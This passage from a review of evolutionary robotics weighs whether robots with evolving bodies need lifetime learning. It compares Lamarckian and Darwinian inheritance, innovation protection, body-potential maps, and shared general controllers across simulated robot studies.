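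Muff and colleagues conclude that novelty hurts Lamarckian evolution and leaves Darwinian evolution almost unaffected. The final scores are weak evidence for this difference, because the drop was significant in the Lamarckian system (p = 0.016) and narrowly missed significance in the Darwinian one (p = 0.071). The scores of newborn robots are better evidence. Lamarckian children that resembled their parents started out much better than those that didn't. Resemblance hardly mattered for the "Darwinian" children, but it could hardly have done so, because in this study they started from random brains.

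Inheriting what parents learned fits awkwardly with Eiben and Hart's argument. They say robots need to learn because children differ from their parents, but the same difference makes the parents' learning less useful to the children. Inheritance therefore shortens infancy most for the children with the least mismatch between body and brain to correct.

It is also hard to show that offspring benefit from the content of what their parents learned. Wu, Li and Yu (2026), in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, studied simulated creatures without evolving bodies, which learn when to rest, harvest food or divide. Some newborns inherited part of what their parents had learned. Others inherited random changes of the same size, affecting the same situations. With learned changes, the population filled its world in all 20 runs, after 2,290 rounds on average. With random changes, it did so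 in 18 runs and averaged 7,160 rounds, counting each failed run as 20,000. In two cruder controls, which spread the random changes over all situations, including impossible ones, the population filled its world in two runs and in none, respectively. With only those controls, the benefit of inheritance would have looked far larger. None of the robot experiments above includes the stricter control.

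### When the environment changes

Learned behaviour suits the conditions in which a robot learned it, so Lamarckian inheritance could do harm if those conditions change before the next generation. In older simulations of artificial life, Paenke and colleagues (2007) found that the advantage of Lamarckian inheritance disappears when the environment changes rapidly. Sasaki and Tokoro (1999) also used such simulations to evolve neural networks in a world where food could turn poisonous, and found that populations adapted better when they passed on less of what they had learned.

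The robots that Luo, Miras and colleagues evolved did not follow this pattern. They had to walk to a series of target points on ground that started flat or rugged and then never changed, switched twice, or switched five times over 30 generations. Lamarckian evolution did better than Darwinian evolution in all six conditions. Its lead was about 33% in the hardest one, which began on rugged ground and switched five times. When flat ground became rugged, Lamarckian fitness dropped suddenly but recovered in the next generation. Darwinian fitness declined for another generation or two and then struggled to recover.

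The team also built four of the best robots, two from each system, and tested them on both kinds of ground. The Lamarckian robots lost about 35% of their simulated fitness and the Darwinian ones about 47%. With two robots per system, this difference could easily be due to chance.

To explain the conflicting results, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) propose in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* that Lamarckian inheritance does worse only if two conditions are both met. The new environment must require behaviour that conflicts with what the old one required, and the robot must be unable to sense which environment it is in. Walking on one rugged surface is good practice for another, so changes of terrain don't meet the first condition. Food that turns poisonous seems to meet it, because a creature that has learned to eat the food now has to avoid it.

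They tested this with simulated soft robots made of up to 25 square cells, some of which expand and contract. Every cell runs a copy of the same small network, so any brain's inputs and outputs fit any body. Each robot had 50 trials to learn, using either Bayesian optimisation or reinforcement learning, and the team ran each setup 20 times for 100 generations.

On rugged ground, Lamarckian inheritance did better than Darwinian inheritance however much the terrain changed between generations, and its lead was largest when the terrain didn't change. The team then put the robots on flat ground and, every generation, reversed the direction they had to travel, so the children of a parent that had learned to move right scored only by moving left. When the robots had no sensor for the direction, Darwinian inheritance did better. Lamarckian robots with reinforcement learning did worst, because that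 method mostly refines the behaviour it starts with. Bayesian optimisation explores more widely, so it could more easily move away from bad inherited behaviour.

The team added one input to the network to indicate the required direction. Lamarckian inheritance now clearly outperformed Darwinian inheritance, and its combination with reinforcement learning went from worst to best. Inherited brains still worked badly in newborns for the first few generations, but after that they worked well even before learning. The lineages had learned to use the sensor to move either way. Darwinian robots had the same sensor but gained nothing from it, perhaps because each robot had to learn only one direction and passed on none of what it learned.

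| Change between generations | Old and new behaviour conflict? | Robot can sense the change? | Better inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rugged ground, new shape | No | No | Lamarckian |
| Direction reversed | Yes | No | Darwinian |
| Direction reversed, with sensor | Yes | Yes | Lamarckian |

The explanation fits the robot results well, but the test used an extreme case. The direction reversed every generation, so what a parent had learned was always exactly wrong for its offspring. If the direction changed every ten generations, nine out of ten generations would inherit useful behaviour, and Lamarckian inheritance might be the better strategy even without a sensor. Adding a sensor also requires designers to know what could change, which is difficult when nobody can specify the robots' environment in advance.

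### Learning from robots other than parents

ARE's archive already gave newborns brains from robots that weren't their parents. In *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (2026), De Bruin, Glette and colleagues asked which robots make the best teachers. Each newborn soft robot could start its 50 trials with eight brains from the previous generation, taken from its parent, the best robots, those with the most similar bodies, or random ones. When the brains didn't come from the parent, the team tried both taking all eight from one teacher and taking one from each of eight teachers. The tasks were to walk on flat ground, climb steps, carry a box, and catch a falling box and carry it.

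Every kind of teaching except that by a single random teacher beat Darwinian inheritance on at least three of the four tasks. Eight random teachers helped on three tasks, so a teacher need not be a relative. Several teachers tended to work better than one, though the difference was only occasionally significant.

Teachers with bodies similar to the learner's were no better than teachers that performed well. This seems to contradict the earlier evidence on resemblance, but these robots' brains were designed to fit any body. De Bruin and colleagues also suspect that the evolved bodies were too alike for similarity to matter.

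They also took the best robots from each setup, discarded their brains and gave the bodies 500 trials to learn again from scratch. On the three tasks they retested, the differences between the setups disappeared. In this experiment, passing on learned brains had produced better brains but not better bodies. An engineer who wants one good body could therefore evolve it without inherited brains and train it thoroughly at the end. The head start would still help in an EvoSphere, where each robot has to pass the maturity test on a limited learning budget.

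## Can evolution do without teaching each new body?

Eiben and Hart's claim that robots with evolved bodies must learn holds only if learning in each body is the only way to keep good bodies with badly matched brains from disappearing before their quality shows. Two serious alternatives are to shield new bodies from competition for a while, or to give every robot the same brain, trained to work in many different bodies.

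### Shielding new bodies from competition

Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines*, imagine a four-legged robot whose controller swings each leg with just enough force for a step. A mutation gives the robot's offspring longer legs, which could make it faster. But its controller still applies the old force, which is too weak for the longer legs, so the offspring does worse than its parent and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm removes it. If this happens to every new body, evolution gets stuck with the bodies it already has.

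Their remedy, morphological innovation protection, gives each robot a "morphological age", the number of generations since its lineage last had a change of body. Each mutation changes either the body or the controller. The algorithm removes a robot only if another one performs better and is no older. The long-legged robot therefore doesn't have to compete with its well-tuned parent, and its descendants can try new controllers in the same body. If one of them outperforms the old design, the algorithm removes the old design because it is older and now performs worse.

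Cheney and colleagues tested this on simulated soft robots of up to 125 cubes, some of which acted as muscles. Over 30 runs of 5,000 generations, the best robots travelled an average of 31.95 cube lengths with protection and 21.72 without it. With protection, about 77 new bodies per run started out worse than their parents but later overtook them, compared with only one or two without it. Protecting new controllers instead of new bodies did not significantly improve performance, so the benefit did not come simply from keeping a more varied population.

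In *Real-World Robot Evolution*, Eiben describes this as the opposite philosophy to an infancy stage, which keeps poor genes out of the population by barring infants from reproduction. Protected robots can reproduce immediately but are hard to remove. Eiben overstates this by writing that they cannot be removed at all during the protected period, when a better robot of the same age or younger can replace them at any time. Such replacement is an advantage of the method because nobody has to choose a learning budget, and unpromising bodies can drop out before the system has done much work on their controllers.

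Eiben replies that the dispute is largely about words, because trying out mutated controllers in an unchanged body amounts to learning. This reply is strongest for physical robots. Each of Cheney and colleagues' runs produced 25 new robots per generation, about half of them with changed bodies. At 12 hours each, the roughly 62,500 changed bodies in a run would take 85 years to build. The controller changes could be tested on existing robots, and those tests would be learning trials in Eiben and Hart's sense. Using protection with physical robots would therefore involve learning in each body, and the remaining disagreement would be about whether robots may reproduce before they finish learning. Di Matteo, Weißl and Eiben (2025) treat that as an open issue in *Fertility During Learning in Evolutionary Robot Systems*.

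### A map of 1.3 million bodies

Researchers usually can't tell how many good bodies an algorithm discards, because nobody trains the discarded ones. Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, solved this by training a controller for every body in a small design space. Their simulated soft robots fit on a grid of three by three cells, each empty, rigid, soft or one of two kinds of muscle, which allows 1,305,840 workable bodies. For each body, an evolutionary algorithm improved a population of 20 controllers over 300 generations, and they used the best result to estimate how well that body could cross flat ground.

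Mertan and Cheney, who later extended the study, then ran three algorithms 100 times each. All three evolve bodies and controllers together, without a separate learning stage. One was innovation protection. Another, age-fitness Pareto optimisation, compares robots by performance and by the age of their whole lineage, counted from a random ancestor. The third, MAP-Elites, keeps the best robot of each of many body types. A run counted as near-optimal if its best body was in the top 15% of the fitness range.

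| Algorithm | Near-optimal runs (of 100) | Runs stuck one change away from a better body |
|---|---|---|
| Age-fitness Pareto optimisation | 17 | 78 |
| MAP-Elites | 22 | 38 |
| Innovation protection | 13 | 57 |

Protection was thus no better than the other methods at finding near-optimal bodies. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Cheney and colleagues had compared protection with no shielding at all, whereas this comparison included age-fitness Pareto optimisation, which also shields newcomers in its own way.

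All three algorithms undervalued new bodies. They measured a new body's performance with the old brain, P(b₂, c₁), rather than its potential, which is its performance with a brain trained for it, P(b₂, c₂*). After a change of body, measured performance fell further than potential did. The algorithms consistently discarded bodies with more potential than the ones they kept. Mertan and Cheney plot how often this happened during evolution and call the rates high, but give no overall percentage.

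They also let evolution select bodies directly by their potential on the map. With a population of only 10, evolution then consistently found near-optimal bodies within 1,000 generations, whereas the three algorithms had mostly failed with 20 robots and 10,000 generations. Good bodies were therefore easy to find once their potential was known, although this comparison leaves out the enormous amount of work needed to make the map.

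Mertan and Cheney write that their findings explain why "if it evolves, it needs to learn", since training a controller gives a better estimate of what a body can do. Their support is notable because Cheney had helped invent innovation protection. But none of the three algorithms had an infancy stage, so the experiment shows that poorly matched brains do harm, but not how much of that harm learning would repair.

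### Bodies that learn slowly

The map also shows that, among the best 1% of bodies, rankings early in training did not correlate with final rankings. Selecting among these bodies after a short infancy would therefore be little better than choosing at random. Mertan and Cheney suspect that this creates a first-mover advantage, in which bodies that evolution happens to select early accumulate better controllers and better bodies that appear later cannot catch up.

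Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, separate how fast a body learns from how well it can eventually perform. Apart from random noise, they describe performance after an amount of training C as

f(C) = A × tanh(α × C / C*)

where A is the body's performance ceiling, α its learning speed and C* the amount of training after which improvement stops. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off towards 1. Suppose one body has a ceiling of 10 and a learning speed of 3, while another has a ceiling of 14 and a speed of 1.5. After a third of the full training, the first scores 7.6 and the second 6.5, so selection favours the first. After full training, they score 10.0 and 12.7.

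In an experiment with soft robots that carried a box, Song and colleagues found no significant correlation between how fast a body learned and how well it could eventually perform among 250 of the best bodies (ρ = 0.05). They then evolved robots with between 200 and 3,000 rounds of reinforcement learning per body. With little training, selection increasingly favoured fast learners over the generations, but with 3,000 rounds, average learning speed stayed about level.

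This casts doubt on the morphological Baldwin effect, Gupta and colleagues' finding that bodies that evolved later learned faster. Song and colleagues attribute the effect to stopping training too early, and point out that performance in Gupta's experiment was still rising when training ended. Their explanation is plausible, but they tested it on soft robots, whereas Gupta's were rigid.

Fully training every body takes many rounds, so Song and colleagues propose a method called AdaControl to reduce the training needed. It trains a whole generation for 500 rounds, then provisionally selects the survivors. If these survivors learn more than 10% faster than the population average, all the robots train for another 100 rounds and the method checks again, up to a limit of 2,000 rounds. Across three tasks, this used 65% to 81% less training than giving every body 3,000 rounds, and the best robots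 were about as good.

These results support the case for learning but count against a short, fixed learning budget, because robots that learn slowly but could eventually perform well would be recycled too early.

### Training in more than one body

Learning only in the final body may also miss good controllers. Mertan and Cheney took the five best bodies on their map, whose best known controllers had all come from runs with innovation protection. They kept each body fixed and trained new controllers for it from scratch in ten runs. For two of the five bodies, they estimated that this training had less than a 1% chance of matching the controller that had evolved with the body.

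Mertan and Cheney attribute this to the evolved controllers having worked in a series of different bodies. If every small change to a controller makes it worse in one body, it may still be able to improve in a slightly different one. When the body changes again, the controller keeps what it has gained. They call this goal-switching and present the evidence as preliminary. They found these cases by searching through 300 evolutionary runs, each of which used twice the computation of a run with a fixed body.

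The finding counts more against training from scratch than against infant learning as Eiben and Hart describe it, because their infant robots start with an inherited brain. If offspring also inherit what their parents learned, a lineage's controller passes through a series of bodies in much the same way.

In *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024), Mertan and Cheney found that evolving bodies around fixed controllers worked better than evolving bodies and controllers together. A fixed controller never adapts to one body at the expense of the next, so evolution can select bodies that suit it. This approach requires no learning, but it limits the robots to what the fixed controller can make a body do.

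### One brain for every body

A general controller is a more promising option because it can respond to its surroundings in whatever body it controls. *If It Evolves It Needs to Learn* dismissed a completely general brain as very challenging to evolve. In *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, Strgar and Kriegman (2025) instead trained one on more than 10 million simulated bodies, which took 56 minutes on eight powerful graphics processors.

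Their soft robots consist of up to 245 point masses with light sensors, connected by up to 1,648 springs that act as motors. The robots have to cross uneven ground to reach a light. The controller is a single neural network with an input for every possible sensor and an output for every possible spring, and the program sets the signals for missing parts to zero. So a new body never has a sensor without an input, Eiben and Hart's example of a complete mismatch. This works because the designers fixed the list of possible parts beforehand.

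The simulator can calculate how each change to the network would affect a robot's movement. At each of 1,400 training steps, Strgar and Kriegman averaged these calculations over 8,192 new random bodies, each with its own terrain and light position. After training, robots whose bodies were new to the network covered an average of 70% of the distance to the light.

They then evolved a population of 8,192 robots without changing the controller any further. Performance came close to the optimum within 100 generations, which took 17 minutes. Combining two parents' bodies produced offspring good enough to survive, and at first did so more often than small mutations. Eiben and Hart's argument starts from random recombination, which did little harm here because the robots had no inherited brains to disrupt.

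However, slightly altered copies of the bodies that best suited the controller replaced the others, which Strgar and Kriegman call diversity collapse. This also happened when they trained a general controller from scratch while the bodies evolved. In another version, they fine-tuned the pretrained controller in every generation, with 30 training steps on the parents and 30 on the offspring. Diversity then increased and performance improved further. By generation 6, these robots did at least as well as those without pretraining did after 180 generations.

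### Who does the learning?

The thesis that evolving bodies require lifetime learning, taken literally, is false in this simulation. The population improved quickly with the frozen controller, even though no robot learned during its life. The thesis assumes that reproduction can produce a brain badly matched to its body, which cannot happen here because the genome contains only a body.

Learning still played a large part, but it took place before evolution and in other bodies. In the fine-tuned version, it also continued in every generation. Each training step simulated 8,192 robots, so every newborn body went through about 30 trials, as many as in some of the infant-learning experiments. In Strgar and Kriegman's method, however, these trials improved one brain shared by the whole population instead of a separate brain for each robot. Hart and Le Goff's *Artificial evolution of robot bodies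 and control* later used a broader framework that combines evolution with both individual and cultural learning.

The question remains open for physical robots. Strgar and Kriegman tested one task with one soft material, one type of sensor and one type of motor, and built none of the robots. Their training method also depends on calculations from the simulator that a physical robot can't provide. They suggest that a controller trained on so many bodies and terrains might cope better with the reality gap, which is plausible but untested. Even if it did, a few trials on each physical robot could still be worthwhile, as they were for ARE's robots.

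### Between one brain and many

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ECo-MoE*, argue that a single shared controller leads to overly conservative bodies and behaviour. To keep the benefits of sharing without forcing all bodies to suit one controller, they use four smaller networks, called experts, and combine the experts' commands with weights that depend on the robot's genome. Similar bodies therefore rely on similar mixtures, and one expert can adapt to a new type of body while the others keep what they have learned.

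On flat ground, the experts and a single network of about the same total size showed no significant difference in performance, and evolution produced snake-like robots with both. The experts did significantly better when robots had to stay upright or cross potholes. General controllers may therefore look most adequate on easy tasks, where different bodies have little need to move differently.

In *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025), Jeon and colleagues sort rigid bodies into 40 groups of similar designs and train one controller per group. They searched about 3 million designs with less than a quarter of the simulation steps that Gupta's method used to search 4,000. The final designs were more varied and did better on several new tasks, although they had to train for those tasks first. *Rapid co-design of Buoyancy-assisted robots for Challenging Locomotion using Gaussian Evolutionary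 Specialists* (2026) also replaces a single universal controller with several specialists that evolve.

Song and colleagues remain sceptical of shared controllers. They argue that a controller passed from generation to generation favours the bodies it learned to control first and fails on new designs, and they still consider training each body separately the most reliable method. Strgar and Kriegman avoid part of this problem by restarting fine-tuning from the pretrained controller every generation, so the controller does not become steadily more specialised.

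General controllers also exist for commercially available robots, but people designed those bodies, which do not evolve. Wang and colleagues describe moving to physical machines as an important next step for evolving robots.
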